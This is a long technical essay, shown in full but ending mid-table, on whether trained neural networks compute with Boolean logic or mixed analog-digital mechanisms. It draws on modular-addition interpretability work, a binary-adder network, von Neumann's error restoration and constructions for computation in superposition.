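The identities for adding angles require products such as cos(wa) × cos(wb). An MLP has only weighted sums and ReLUs, and researchers took almost two years to explain how it gets the same result.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the MLP computes by running all 12,769 pairs and comparing the neurons' combined outputs with cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). These functions explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance, so the researchers concluded that the MLP was multiplying, though they did not explain how it did so.

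After studying other toy networks, one of the researchers guessed that the MLP multiplied by subtracting squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals ((x + y)/2)² − ((x − y)/2)². With x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, this gives 0.4225 − 0.0225 = 0.4. A few ReLUs can approximate the curve of a square with straight segments, so it was plausible that a network would multiply this way. Analog computers used the same identity to multiply voltages.

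This guess was wrong, at least for the networks that Yip, Agrawal and colleagues studied in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They found that the MLP approximates an integral. They used p = 59 and a simpler transformer, whose attention always averages the two inputs. The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, so its angle is w(a + b)/2 (or the opposite direction). The MLP therefore has to double the angle.

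Each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle fixed by its weights. Leaving aside a scale factor that all neurons share, it computes ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). Its weight to answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with the phase doubled. If the phases cover the circle evenly, the sum over neurons approximates

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, multiplied by a constant.

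The approximation works like estimating the area under a curve by dividing it into strips. Each neuron supplies one strip. The strip's height is the curve's value at that neuron's phase, and the sizes of the neuron's weights set its width. For the right answer, the exact area is 0.667. With evenly spaced phases, including one at zero, 8 neurons give 0.785, 16 give 0.693 and 32 give 0.673. The neurons' total approximates the product, although no individual neuron multiplies anything.

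This calculation depends on how strongly each neuron fires. Suppose every active neuron counted as 1 and every inactive one as 0. The active neurons would cover exactly half the circle, and the integral of cos(wc + 2φ) over half a circle is zero. All answers would then get the same score, so the signs that were enough for the image classifiers of Göring and colleagues would not be enough here. If neurons instead counted as "on" only above half their maximum strength, the total would again be a wave that peaks at the right answer. So the mechanism needs more than the ReLU's own on/off state, but it may not need great precision.

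Yip and colleagues used the integral to prove a limit on the MLP's error. The curve's slope is never more than 2, which limits how far each strip can be from the true area. They added up the largest possible error for every strip, with an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled. For the part of the ReLU that contributes to the integral, this guarantees a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The actual error was only 0.03 to 0.05, because many of the strips' errors cancel, while the proof assumes that they all have the same sign.

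Even a loose guarantee is useful because it comes from the weights alone. Checking every input, as Nanda and colleagues did, amounts to listing what the MLP does on each one. A bound below 1 that takes far fewer steps to compute shows that the integral captures real structure in the weights.

The main signal almost disappears when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is then close to the centre. Most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b))·cos(w(a + b − c)). This term, which is also continuous, favours the right answer just when the main signal is weak, and Yip and colleagues describe it as compensating for that weakness.

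The integral fits some networks better than others. Yip and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 0.1 for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

### One algorithm or several

Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers learn one of two algorithms for modular addition. In the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues described, attention helps to multiply the inputs, while in the "pizza" algorithm it only averages them. If small networks could learn unrelated mechanisms for the same task, studying one network might teach us little about another.

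In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the "clock" and "pizza" mechanisms are the same. They compared hundreds of trained networks, examining all the neurons of one frequency together. In both "clock" and "pizza" networks, the values entering those neurons formed a flat disc, as they would if the network added two points on a circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. A network that received the two inputs side by side formed a doughnut shape, of which the disc is a flattened version. They conclude that the "clock" mechanism is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". This revises Nanda and colleagues' account of where the product comes from, but not their formula for the scores.

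He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the doubled phases again in a network with 512 neurons and no attention, using p = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and the neurons of each frequency had nearly equal strengths and evenly spread phases. He and colleagues describe the result as majority voting, because each neuron's signal is noisy and the noise cancels in the total, though the votes have real-valued sizes. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that with random rather than evenly spaced phases, the chance of a correct answer still approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

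The cancellation leaves a trace that logic gates would not. He and colleagues prove that the network approximates a "flawed indicator function", where a perfect one would be high for the right answer and equally low for all others. The flaw is easiest to see with neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Averaging over evenly spread phases then gives

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c))

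For 3 + 5 with p = 23, the score summed over all 11 possible frequencies is 5.25 for the right answer, 8. It is about 2.4 for 6 and 10, which are twice 3 and twice 5, and −0.5 for every other answer. If logic gates computed 3 + 5, there would be no reason for 6 and 10 to score higher than the other wrong answers.

McCracken and colleagues offer a more general description that is closer to logic, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If p = 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after dividing the answer by 7 and by 13 determine the answer. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the answer must be 10. A network could do this digitally, with each neuron switching on for one group of answers. The right answer would be the only one in every active group.

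A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so exact groups are impossible. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use approximate groups instead. At frequency 14, for example, the answers 8 and 16 places from the right one almost line up with it. Neurons respond to the whole group, but more weakly to members further away, and the output adds their responses. The number of frequencies depended little on whether the modulus was prime, so the networks apparently kept the approximate method even where an exact digital one was available, which favours the continuous reading.

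Similar mechanisms appear in other settings. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports a neuron that closely matches the predicted wave in a transformer that also has to look up the values of variables. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the products from the angle identities in a model that generates an image of the answer. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron does not always settle on a single frequency.

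### Curve detectors

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, which have graded responses, are an example from a less artificial task. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced how the network builds these detectors from earlier neurons that detect lines and edges. They then used the same ideas to set the weights of a second network by hand, and showed both networks synthetic curves. The handmade detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of angles and sizes.

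Rebuilding the mechanism was a demanding test because the researchers could not rely on training to fill gaps in their explanation. The graded response could also be useful. If a curve lies between the preferred angles of two detectors, the balance between their responses indicates its angle more precisely than two on/off signals could. But the comparison covered only the detectors' own responses, so it does not show whether later layers use the exact strengths or only the presence of a curve.

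### What a list of features leaves out

Some interpretability researchers guess that most computations in neural networks are closer to continuous than to Boolean. One reason is that mechanisms with a neat logical description may be less tidy in real language models. For example, an induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. Its rule seems to be "if this word appeared before, copy the word that followed it", but real induction heads also do many other things, and their behaviour depends partly on meaning. This guess comes from experience with such models, and nobody has measured what share of their computation is continuous.

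A separate argument is that some of what a network does may not pass through discrete features. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A chess program might store an explicit representation of the board, but it still has to work out a legal move from it. If every such step needed another stored representation, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave in a certain way, without any part that represents the rule. Similarly, a program that chooses a move by searching thousands of positions may have no single internal value that represents its reason for the choice.

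A long list of discovered features doesn't answer this objection, because the method used to find them can create discreteness. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six features are enough to describe this, but a sparse autoencoder with enough capacity could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red square". Similarly, if a network represents numbers as points on a circle, the autoencoder could learn many features that are each active for a few neighbouring numbers, and the list would look Boolean even though the network was using an angle.

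Both points weaken one argument for the Boolean reading, which assumes that the features found are the whole mechanism. But they don't show that the missing computation is continuous, since a search through chess positions can be entirely discrete and a tacit rule could consist of logic gates.

### Is toy arithmetic representative?

A defender of the Boolean view could reply that modular addition is a special case. Its answers repeat in a cycle, so a circle represents them unusually well, and few facts about language have that structure. A network that classifies sentences as French or not has no natural angle to compute. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they studied small transformers on a simple task that a single circuit can solve, whereas larger models use many circuits for harder tasks. It would take separate evidence to show whether language models represent even ordinary numbers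 this way.

The reply is strong, but it applies equally to the Boolean experiments, since Adler and colleagues found ANDs and ORs in networks they had trained on tasks made of ANDs and ORs. Modular addition is arguably the fairer test, because its inputs and outputs are just as discrete. A standard binary adder could solve it by writing each number in seven bits and subtracting 113 when the sum is 113 or more. Networks could have learned something similar, but the ones researchers have analyzed learned to use sine and cosine waves.

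Modular addition takes only one step, which is a harder problem for the continuous interpretation. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on chains of modular additions, subtractions and multiplications, in which later steps can use earlier results. The training problems had up to 32 values, and the test problems had up to 128. Standard transformers that wrote out their working became much less accurate as the problems grew. A modified transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly solved the larger problems perfectly.

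Altabaa and colleagues found a modular addition mechanism in their model's MLP like the one Nanda and colleagues had described. The model, which handled long chains, used continuous arithmetic within each step, but they had designed it to convert its internal state to discrete values between steps. The discrete values may not fully explain its success on long chains, because they were combined with other changes, including training on the intermediate results and a way to correct errors.

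## The case for a mixed-signal description

A network trained on modular addition takes in whole numbers and outputs a whole number, but it computes the answer using sine and cosine waves. Many learned mechanisms may likewise use continuous arithmetic to get from discrete inputs to discrete outputs. A mixed-signal description focuses on the conversions between discrete and continuous values, because that is where a small disturbance either disappears or produces a wrong answer.

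### A network that adds binary numbers

Casey Primozic's blog post *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a small network of this kind. It takes two 8-bit numbers as 16 inputs, with −1 for each 0 and +1 for each 1, and returns the eight bits of their sum. Sums above 255 wrap around, starting again from 0.

Primozic expected the network to build logic gates. A standard binary adder adds the columns from right to left, passing any carry to the next, so adding 1 to 11111111 sends a carry through all eight columns. He thought the network might need at least eight layers to do this. Three layers were enough, with 12, 10 and 8 neurons and 422 weights and biases in total. However, networks this small reached a perfect solution only from some random starting points.

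To make the weights readable, Primozic repeatedly rounded those close to simple values, such as 0.5 or −0.25, and let training continue. In the first layer, the weights roughly doubled from each bit to the next, and most were the same for both numbers. One neuron, for instance, had weights of about 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 for the four lowest bits of each number. He recognised this as a digital-to-analog converter, a circuit that turns bits into a single voltage by giving each bit twice the influence of the one below it. Because the network uses the same weights for both numbers, one weighted sum both converts and adds them.

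Adding binary numbers with a weighted sum needs no carries, as a 3-bit example shows. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the sum for 101 + 011 (5 + 3) is (4 + 0 + 1) + (0 + 2 + 1) = 8. An analog-to-digital converter could then read the bits back. Since 8 is above 7.5, the first bit is 1, and the converter subtracts 8. The remaining 0 is below 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the other three bits are 0 and the result is 1000.

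Each first-layer neuron in Primozic's network forms its own sum on its own scale, so the network does not hold one graded sum and read it off like this. The neuron passes its sum through Ameo, an activation function Primozic designed, whose curve resembles one period of a flattened sine wave. As the sum of the two numbers rises, the neuron's output goes up and down. The neurons he plotted had periods of 4, 8 and 32. Binary digits also repeat in counting. The 4s digit is 0 four times and then 1 four times, so a single neuron with a period of 8 can supply it. The later layers combine the waves, and their tanh functions push the results towards −1 and 1.

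Besides acting as a converter, the first layer compares some of the bits. In six of its twelve neurons, the bits at one position have a weight near 1 for one number and near −1 for the other. The two contributions cancel when the bits agree and add up to about 2 or −2 when they differ, so this part of the neuron compares the bits, much as XOR does. In one of the six, these are the lowest bits, whose XOR is the last digit of the answer.

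How much this example shows depends on Ameo, which Primozic designed for logic. According to his companion post, *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*, a single Ameo neuron can compute any Boolean function of two inputs, including XOR, and 224 of the 256 functions of three inputs exactly. The network could therefore have learned gates easily, but it mostly did something else. However, Ameo's curve rises and falls, which also makes waves easy to learn. Primozic got much the same solution when he replaced Ameo with a sine, but a sine rises and falls too. He also allows that the result may be a fluke of his architecture. The modular-addition networks are some reassurance, since many of them built their waves from ReLUs.

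### The cost of precision

A graded signal needs fewer parts, but it has to be accurate. Two 8-bit numbers have 511 possible sums, from 0 to 510. On a signal that runs from 0 to 1, neighbouring sums are about 0.002 apart. With thresholds halfway between them, the noise margin is about 0.001, and a larger disturbance can change the answer.

Spreading the sum over more wires widens the margin. Nine binary digits are enough for 511 sums, and so are three wires with eight levels each:

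| Wires | Levels per wire | Margin on each wire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.5 |

The middle row is a simple version of the hybrid that Sarpeshkar recommends, in which each wire has an optimal signal-to-noise ratio. The best number of levels depends on how noisy the wires are and how many resources each wire uses.

Primozic's waves also divide up the work, but unevenly. Suppose a network reads the digit worth 2^k from the sign of an ideal sine wave, sin(π(s + ½)/2^k), where s is the sum. The wave's smallest distance from zero is sin(π/2^(k+1)), which is 1 for the 1s digit, 0.38 for the 4s digit and only 0.012 for the 128s digit. Noise added after the wave would therefore damage the highest digit first, and a tanh would need a gain of about 120 to turn 0.012 into 0.9. The real network can do better, because Ameo's wave is flatter at the top than a sine and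 the later layers combine several waves.

### Why chains of gates need restoration

A logic gate that works on its own can fail when its inputs come from other gates. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* describes a neuron that computes AND by multiplying each input by 1/3 and adding the results. Two 1s give 0.67, which counts as true because it is above the rounding threshold of 0.5. If two of these unrounded outputs went into another such gate, it would return 0.44, which counts as false.

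The ReLU version of AND returns exactly 1 for two 1s, but when its inputs are below 1, their shortfalls add up. For two signals at level v, it returns 2v − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The shortfall doubles at every gate, so a signal at 0.9 falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. Even a signal at 0.999 reaches 0 after ten gates.

Two more ReLUs can stop the decay, combined like the pair described earlier but with a gain of 2:

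r(v) = 2·ReLU(v − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(v − 0.75)

This function returns 0 for any input up to 0.25 and 1 for any input from 0.75 to 1, so it restores 0.8 to 1. The table shows a signal passing through four AND gates, with and without this function after each gate.

| Starting level | Without restoration | With restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.85 | 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.9, 1, 1, 1 |
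| 0.80 | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 |

The dividing line is 5/6, or about 0.83. Signals above it recover and signals below it die out.

*Rotations in Superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this restoring function in a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network contains many small circuits, each of which rotates a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle at every layer, but only if an on/off indicator is 1. The rotation is continuous and the indicator is discrete, so the design is mixed-signal, although the post doesn't use that term. One coordinate of the new vector is

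ReLU(rotated value + 2·indicator − 1) − indicator

When the indicator is 1, the ReLU's input is the rotated value plus 1. The vector's length is at most 1, so this input is never negative, and subtracting the indicator from the ReLU's output leaves the rotated value. When the indicator is 0, the input is at most 0, so the output is 0.

Noise affects the two kinds of signal differently. At each layer, the restoring function removes any error of up to 0.25 in the indicator. Copying the indicator with a single ReLU(2v − 1) would double an error at every layer, as a chain of ANDs does. An error in the vector of an active circuit persists, because nothing in the circuit indicates which angle or length was correct.

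The researchers fitted 557 four-neuron circuits into layers of 1,000 neurons, so the circuits had to share neurons. With up to three circuits active at once, the average circuit beat a trivial guess for the first three of the five measured rotations. Errors grew faster than the calculations predicted once noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off. Those neurons added more noise, which switched on others, a failure the post calls a "seizure". It began with the indicators of inactive circuits, where an engineer doing a noise-margin analysis would look, and spread from there.

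### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the same problem for machines and brains. His lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published in 1956) replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if nearly all its wires are active and "no" if nearly none are. Simple gates then combine the bundles wire by wire.

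Von Neumann found that errors in the two bundles that decide a gate's output approximately add up, as they do in the ReLU version of AND. With bundles of five wires, two inputs that each have four active wires can produce an output with only three. He concluded that a reliable machine needs "restoring organs" as well as the organs that do the logic. He pointed out that electrical circuits already had them, since some vacuum tubes performed operations while others amplified.

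Von Neumann's restoring organ takes wires three at a time and outputs the majority value. If a fraction α of the wires are active at the input, the fraction at the output is about 3α² − 2α³. A level of 0.8 becomes 0.90, then 0.97 and then nearly 1, while 0.2 falls towards 0 in the same way. Even in the most favourable arrangement, restoration in this scheme works only if each organ errs less than one time in six.

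Von Neumann also considered letting a bundle's level stand for any number from 0 to 1. Such a machine would carry more information with fewer parts, and a simple arrangement of wires could average two numbers. But even with 20,000 wires per bundle, each operation could introduce an error of around 1 per cent, and the result would be mostly noise after a moderate number of operations. He thought the nervous system might tolerate this because its chains are short, perhaps ten neurons from the senses to the muscles. For longer chains he proposed a staircase-shaped restoring curve, which engineers would call a quantizer, that pushes a level to the nearest of several steps rather than to 0 or 1. He described the nervous system's signals as apparently "mixed, part digital, part analog".

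In *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (2022), Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues looked for a better way to correct errors than copying. A majority vote among copies quickly suppresses on/off errors, but averaging N copies of a noisy real number reduces the noise only by a factor of √N, so a tenfold improvement takes a hundred copies. The researchers instead used a code based on grid cells, neurons that track an animal's position with firing patterns that repeat at several spacings.

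The code stores a number as its position within several repeating cycles. With cycles of 3 and 5, the number 8 is two thirds of the way through the first and three fifths of the way through the second. To decode the stored positions, the network scores each whole number from 0 to 14 and returns the one with the highest score. The score is a sum of cosines, one per cycle, and each cosine is 1 if the number's position in that cycle exactly matches the stored one. If noise moves both stored positions forward by a twentieth of a cycle, 8 scores 1.90 and the best wrong answer, 14, scores 1.54, so the network still returns exactly 8 and the noise doesn't affect the output.

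Zlokapa and colleagues prove that noisy neurons can use such codes to compute any Boolean formula. For a formula with N gates and an error probability ε, the number of neurons grows in proportion to N·log(N/ε) if the noise stays below certain thresholds. For 1,000 gates, reducing the chance of an error from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about 1.5 times as many neurons. They estimate that the noise in real neurons is low enough, although nobody has shown that brains compute this way.

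The decoder's score has the same form as the score in the modular-addition networks, where cosines of several frequencies all peak together only at the right answer. This suggests that the extra frequencies in those networks act as an error-correcting code, although the comparison is an interpretation. The code's reliability still depends on a discrete step, in which the decoder chooses from a finite list. If any value could be correct, the decoder would have no way to tell which values were errors.

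These theorems do not transfer directly to trained networks. They assume independent random noise, and von Neumann's bundles need their wires scrambled between stages to keep errors from becoming correlated. Interference between features is not independent random noise, so the errors it causes can be correlated. The theorems also show only that reliable designs exist, not that training finds them.

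### Restoring levels and filtering directions

A network can clean up a signal without making it digital. Suppose a feature points along the first axis of a two-dimensional space and has a strength of 0.8. Its vector is (0.8, 0), and noise changes it to (0.84, 0.1). Direction filtering removes the second coordinate, which belongs to no feature, and returns (0.84, 0). This signal is still analog, and its strength is still off by 0.04. Level restoration would also push the strength to the nearest allowed level and return (1, 0).

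In superposition, feature directions overlap, so a network can't filter by deleting an empty axis. It could instead apply a threshold to each feature's strength, as a JumpReLU autoencoder does. This would make a discrete decision about which features are present while keeping their strengths continuous.

Varying a feature's strength slightly, and separately disturbing the activation in other directions, would distinguish these possibilities:

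| Mechanism | An active feature's strength rises from 0.80 to 0.84 | A small disturbance outside the feature directions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic without cleaning | Later values shift in proportion | Passes through |
| Direction filtering | Later values shift in proportion | Disappears |
| Level restoration | Nothing changes | Disappears |

Disturbing a network in a random direction cannot show that it is digital. In a space with 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream, a random disturbance typically has only about 1/√768, or 4 per cent, of its length along any one feature, so a filter would remove nearly all of it. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) expect error correction to make a network respond nonlinearly to small changes along specific directions, and they cite activation plateaus in GPT-2 small as weak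 evidence for it. Their theory covers only features that are on or off, though they think it plausible that continuous features are also common. A plateau along a feature's own direction would be much better evidence for level restoration than one along a random direction.

### Attention and tokens as quantizers

The softmax step in attention can act as a threshold. It turns a head's matching scores into proportions by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With two tokens whose scores differ by Δ, the higher-scoring token gets a proportion of 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). If Δ is 5, this is 0.993, and lowering Δ by 0.5 changes it only to 0.989. If Δ is 0.5, the proportion is 0.62, and the same reduction takes it to 0.50. So a small change in the scores affects the proportions much less when the gap between the scores is large.

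In longer texts, a token needs a larger lead in score to get the same share of attention. A token that scores 5 points above each of 999 others gets only 13 per cent of the attention, and it needs a lead of about 11.5 points to get 99 per cent. Softmax also never gives a weight of exactly 0 or 1, so the other tokens always contribute a little.

Even an attention head that selects one token perfectly copies a vector of real numbers, including any noise in it. Such a head is therefore more like an analog switch, which connects one of several wires to an output without changing the voltage, than like a comparator. Some heads don't select tokens at all, such as those in Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network, which worked as nearly linear multipliers.

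The choice of an output token is a better candidate. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program that runs the model picks one, either the highest or a random draw weighted by the scores. The next step starts from that token's stored vector, which is the same whether the token won narrowly or easily. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice carries at most about 17 bits and discards the small differences between scores. A model that writes out its working therefore quantizes its intermediate results at every token, similar to the way Altabaa and colleagues' model converts its state to discrete values between steps. Wrong tokens are quantized too, so they are passed to later steps as exactly as correct ones.

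Choosing a token is only partly like digital rounding. When the program draws tokens at random, how often each token appears over many runs changes smoothly with the scores. A disturbance inside the network at one token can also reach later ones, even after the program chooses a token, because attention heads can read the keys and values stored for earlier tokens, and these aren't rounded to a few levels.

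### Do the electronic terms add anything?

A sceptic could say that the mixed-signal description only renames known facts. Researchers already knew that networks add numbers, flatten large values and pick the highest score, and calling these steps conversion, restoration and quantization explains nothing further. Almost any network that takes in tokens and puts out tokens would count as mixed-signal. Von Neumann warned against confusing the real world with the models people build to explain it.

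The distinction between Boolean and mixed-signal mechanisms is useful if it predicts which errors a mechanism makes, and for addition it does. In 101 + 011 (5 + 3 = 8), a logic-gate adder that loses one carry returns 6, 4 or 0, depending on which carry it loses. A slightly disturbed graded sum returns 7 or 9. An answer of 7 is off by only one, but in binary it is 0111 instead of 1000, so all four digits are wrong. A Boolean mechanism should therefore make errors the size of a digit's place value, while a mixed-signal one should make numerically small errors, even when they change many digits.

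The size of errors is more informative about the mechanism than their frequency. A mixed-signal adder that reads only the 8s digit would err more often when the true sum is 8 than when it is 12, because 8 is next to the threshold. But a faulty logic adder might also fail just past such a threshold, because sums there can involve long chains of carries.

The prediction can be tested only if a researcher can locate the threshold before looking at the mistakes. Otherwise any place with many errors could count as a threshold. For Primozic's adder, the first-layer weights he printed and the formula for Ameo determine where each wave changes sign. A researcher could add noise to the first-layer sums and check whether the wrong digits appear at those points. Finding the threshold in a language model is much harder, because a researcher must first identify which internal quantity the model compares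 with it.

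## Do networks that share neurons between gates have to suppress noise?

In computation in superposition, a network computes more logic gates than it has neurons. It must use each neuron for several gates, so an active feature also disturbs unrelated gates. The feature channel codes that Adler and colleagues found in networks with one hidden layer are a small example. In deeper networks the disturbance can build up, as it does in a chain of AND gates, so designers have had to add steps that remove it.

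### Computing every pair with few neurons

Hänni and colleagues built their theory around a task they call universal AND. A network receives m features, each on or off, with at most s on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. For each pair, some weighted sum of the neurons' outputs has to come within a small error ε of the right answer, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise.

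The size of ε matters because a weighted sum of the inputs already approximates AND without any neurons. The formula (x + y)/2 − 1/4 gives −0.25, 0.25 or 0.75 when neither, one or both inputs are on, so it is always off by exactly 1/4. Errors this large make the outputs unusable for further logic. Adding the approximations for "A and B" and "C and D" gives (A + B + C + D − 1)/2, and so does adding those for "A and C" and "B and D", so the sum can't be used to tell which features formed a pair. The network needs neurons only to bring the error below 1/4, so computing a gate in this task mostly means reducing noise.

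Hänni and colleagues compute the AND of each pair of inputs without using a separate neuron for each pair. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so it stays at 0 unless at least two of its inputs are on. The next layer reads "A and B" by averaging all the neurons that receive both A and B.

Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each input has a 10 per cent chance of reaching each neuron. Any two inputs then share about 100 neurons, and any three share about 10. If A, B and C are on and all other inputs are off, the average readings are:

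| Pair | Right answer | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.10 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.20 |
| D and E | 0 | 0.03 |

All 100 neurons for "A and B" fire, and the 10 that also receive C output 2 instead of 1. About 19 of the 100 neurons for "A and D" fire by mistake, because they also receive B or C. With a million neurons and a 1 per cent chance of connection, each pair would still share 100 neurons, but the false reading for "A and D" would fall from 0.20 to 0.02.

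The number of inputs, m, barely affects these errors. It matters only because every pair of inputs has to share enough neurons, and with more pairs, it is more likely that at least one shares too few. The required number of neurons therefore grows only with powers of log m.

### Why overlapping inputs need more neurons

This calculation assumes that each input has its own wire. In the middle of a network, the m features would already overlap in a space of d dimensions, so each neuron would read them with errors. Hänni and colleagues report that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough in this case, ignoring logarithmic factors.

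The exponent comes from adding up the errors in one neuron. If feature directions are random, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√d. Each feature reaches a neuron with a probability of roughly 1/√d, so the neuron reads about m/√d features. Errors with random signs partly cancel, and n errors of size e add up to about √n·e. The neuron's total error is therefore about

√(m/√d) × 1/√d = √m / d^(3/4)

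The total error stays below 1 if the number of neurons, d, is larger than m^(2/3), where m is the number of features. With a million features, the threshold is 10,000 neurons. Each neuron then reads about 10,000 features with an error of about 0.01 each, so the total error is √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. The paper also proves that fewer neurons can be enough for a single layer, but its method for stacking layers needs m^(2/3).

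### Removing errors between layers

In a version of the theory with random weights, the bound on the error grows by a factor of about √s with each layer of gates, where s is the number of features on at once. With four features on, the bound roughly doubles with each layer, so an error of 0.01 could exceed 0.5 after six layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer of gates.

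The correction layer reads every feature, errors included, and writes it to a new random set of neurons, adding 1 to some and −1 to others. Each neuron's total then passes through a staircase function, which the researchers build from pieces of the form

3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

The staircase has flat steps at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each step covers every value within 1/3 of its integer. A total of 1.2 becomes exactly 1. A total of 1.4 falls on the slope between two steps and becomes 1.2. A total of 1.7 becomes 2, which is wrong if the true value was 1. The staircase needs levels besides 0 and 1 because the signs can be negative and two active features sometimes share a neuron.

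An engineer would call this level restoration with a noise margin of 1/3. It closely resembles the staircase that von Neumann proposed for long chains of operations, although Hänni and colleagues describe it only as error correction. The correction outputs a fresh copy of the features, in which the remaining errors come from overlaps in the new code. A network of width d that alternates gates and correction can emulate a circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, at twice the circuit's depth. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of the number of features.

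Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found a construction that needs fewer neurons, roughly √g times a logarithmic factor to compute g ANDs. They also proved that computing with features takes exponentially more neurons than are needed to store them.

All these results describe very large networks, and the logarithmic factors they omit are not small. In the random-subset construction, the exact probability of a connection is (log m)²/√d. With m = 1 million features and d = 10,000 neurons, this is about 1.9, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The theory therefore shows how the required network size grows, but not how many gates a network of realistic size can hold.

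### The objection that interference is not random

The calculation above assumes that errors have random signs. An early critic of the theory objected that interference is not random, because the same combination of features always causes the same errors. If the 10,000 errors of 0.01 all had the same sign, they would add up to 100 instead of 1. To keep the total below 1, each neuron could read only about √d features, and m could not be much larger than d, so sharing neurons would gain almost nothing.

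Another reason to expect errors with the same sign is that the outputs of ReLU neurons are never negative, so the features they compute overlap positively. In the example with 10,000 neurons, "A and B" and "A and C" share 10 of their 100 neurons, while "A and B" and "D and E" share about one. A bias can subtract the average overlap, but gates that share an input, as gates in real computations often do, still overlap more than average.

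In the hand-built networks that Hänni and colleagues study, the correction layer assigns its plus and minus signs at random, independently of the features it receives. They prove that the chance of failure is negligible for any given input, even one chosen by an adversary before the signs are drawn. If the number of active features is fixed, there are also few enough possible inputs that at least one set of weights works for all of them. But training does not draw weights independently of the data, so the proof does not show that errors in a trained network cancel.

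Later designs pack many small networks, or circuits, rather than single gates into one large network. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, report that an earlier design of this kind relied on a miscalculation of how errors pass through several layers, and that its errors grow out of control. In their corrected construction, most of the error comes from active circuits leaking into inactive ones. Each circuit can use only a small fraction of the large network's neurons, and Linsefors expects this limit to apply to almost any multi-layer scheme.

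The hand-built network in *Rotations in Superposition*, which restores its on/off indicators at every layer, also limits how much its circuits overlap. No two circuits share more than one neuron, which the error calculation assumes. Each indicator is stored on six pairs of neurons, and using more pairs would break this limit.

This design works only in a narrow range at small sizes. One of the designers suggests that it works when T·(n/D)² is below about 0.004, for T circuits of n neurons each in layers of D neurons. With four-neuron circuits and 1,000 neurons per layer, this allows 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held at 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. Gibson's *Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* (2025) describes a design with no error, but exactly one of its circuits may be active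 at a time.

These designs overcome the objection by controlling which neurons the circuits share or how many circuits are active, so they do not show that interference averages out by itself.

### What training finds for universal AND

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on universal AND to see whether they would find the theoretical construction. A typical network had 100 inputs, with exactly three on at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs. Each input had its own wire, so any interference came from sharing the neurons.

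The trained networks did not use small random subsets. Every neuron read every input, with one of two weights. Typical values were 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs x and y, the neurons therefore fall into four groups according to the weights they give x and y. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, their outputs are:

| x | y | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
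|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
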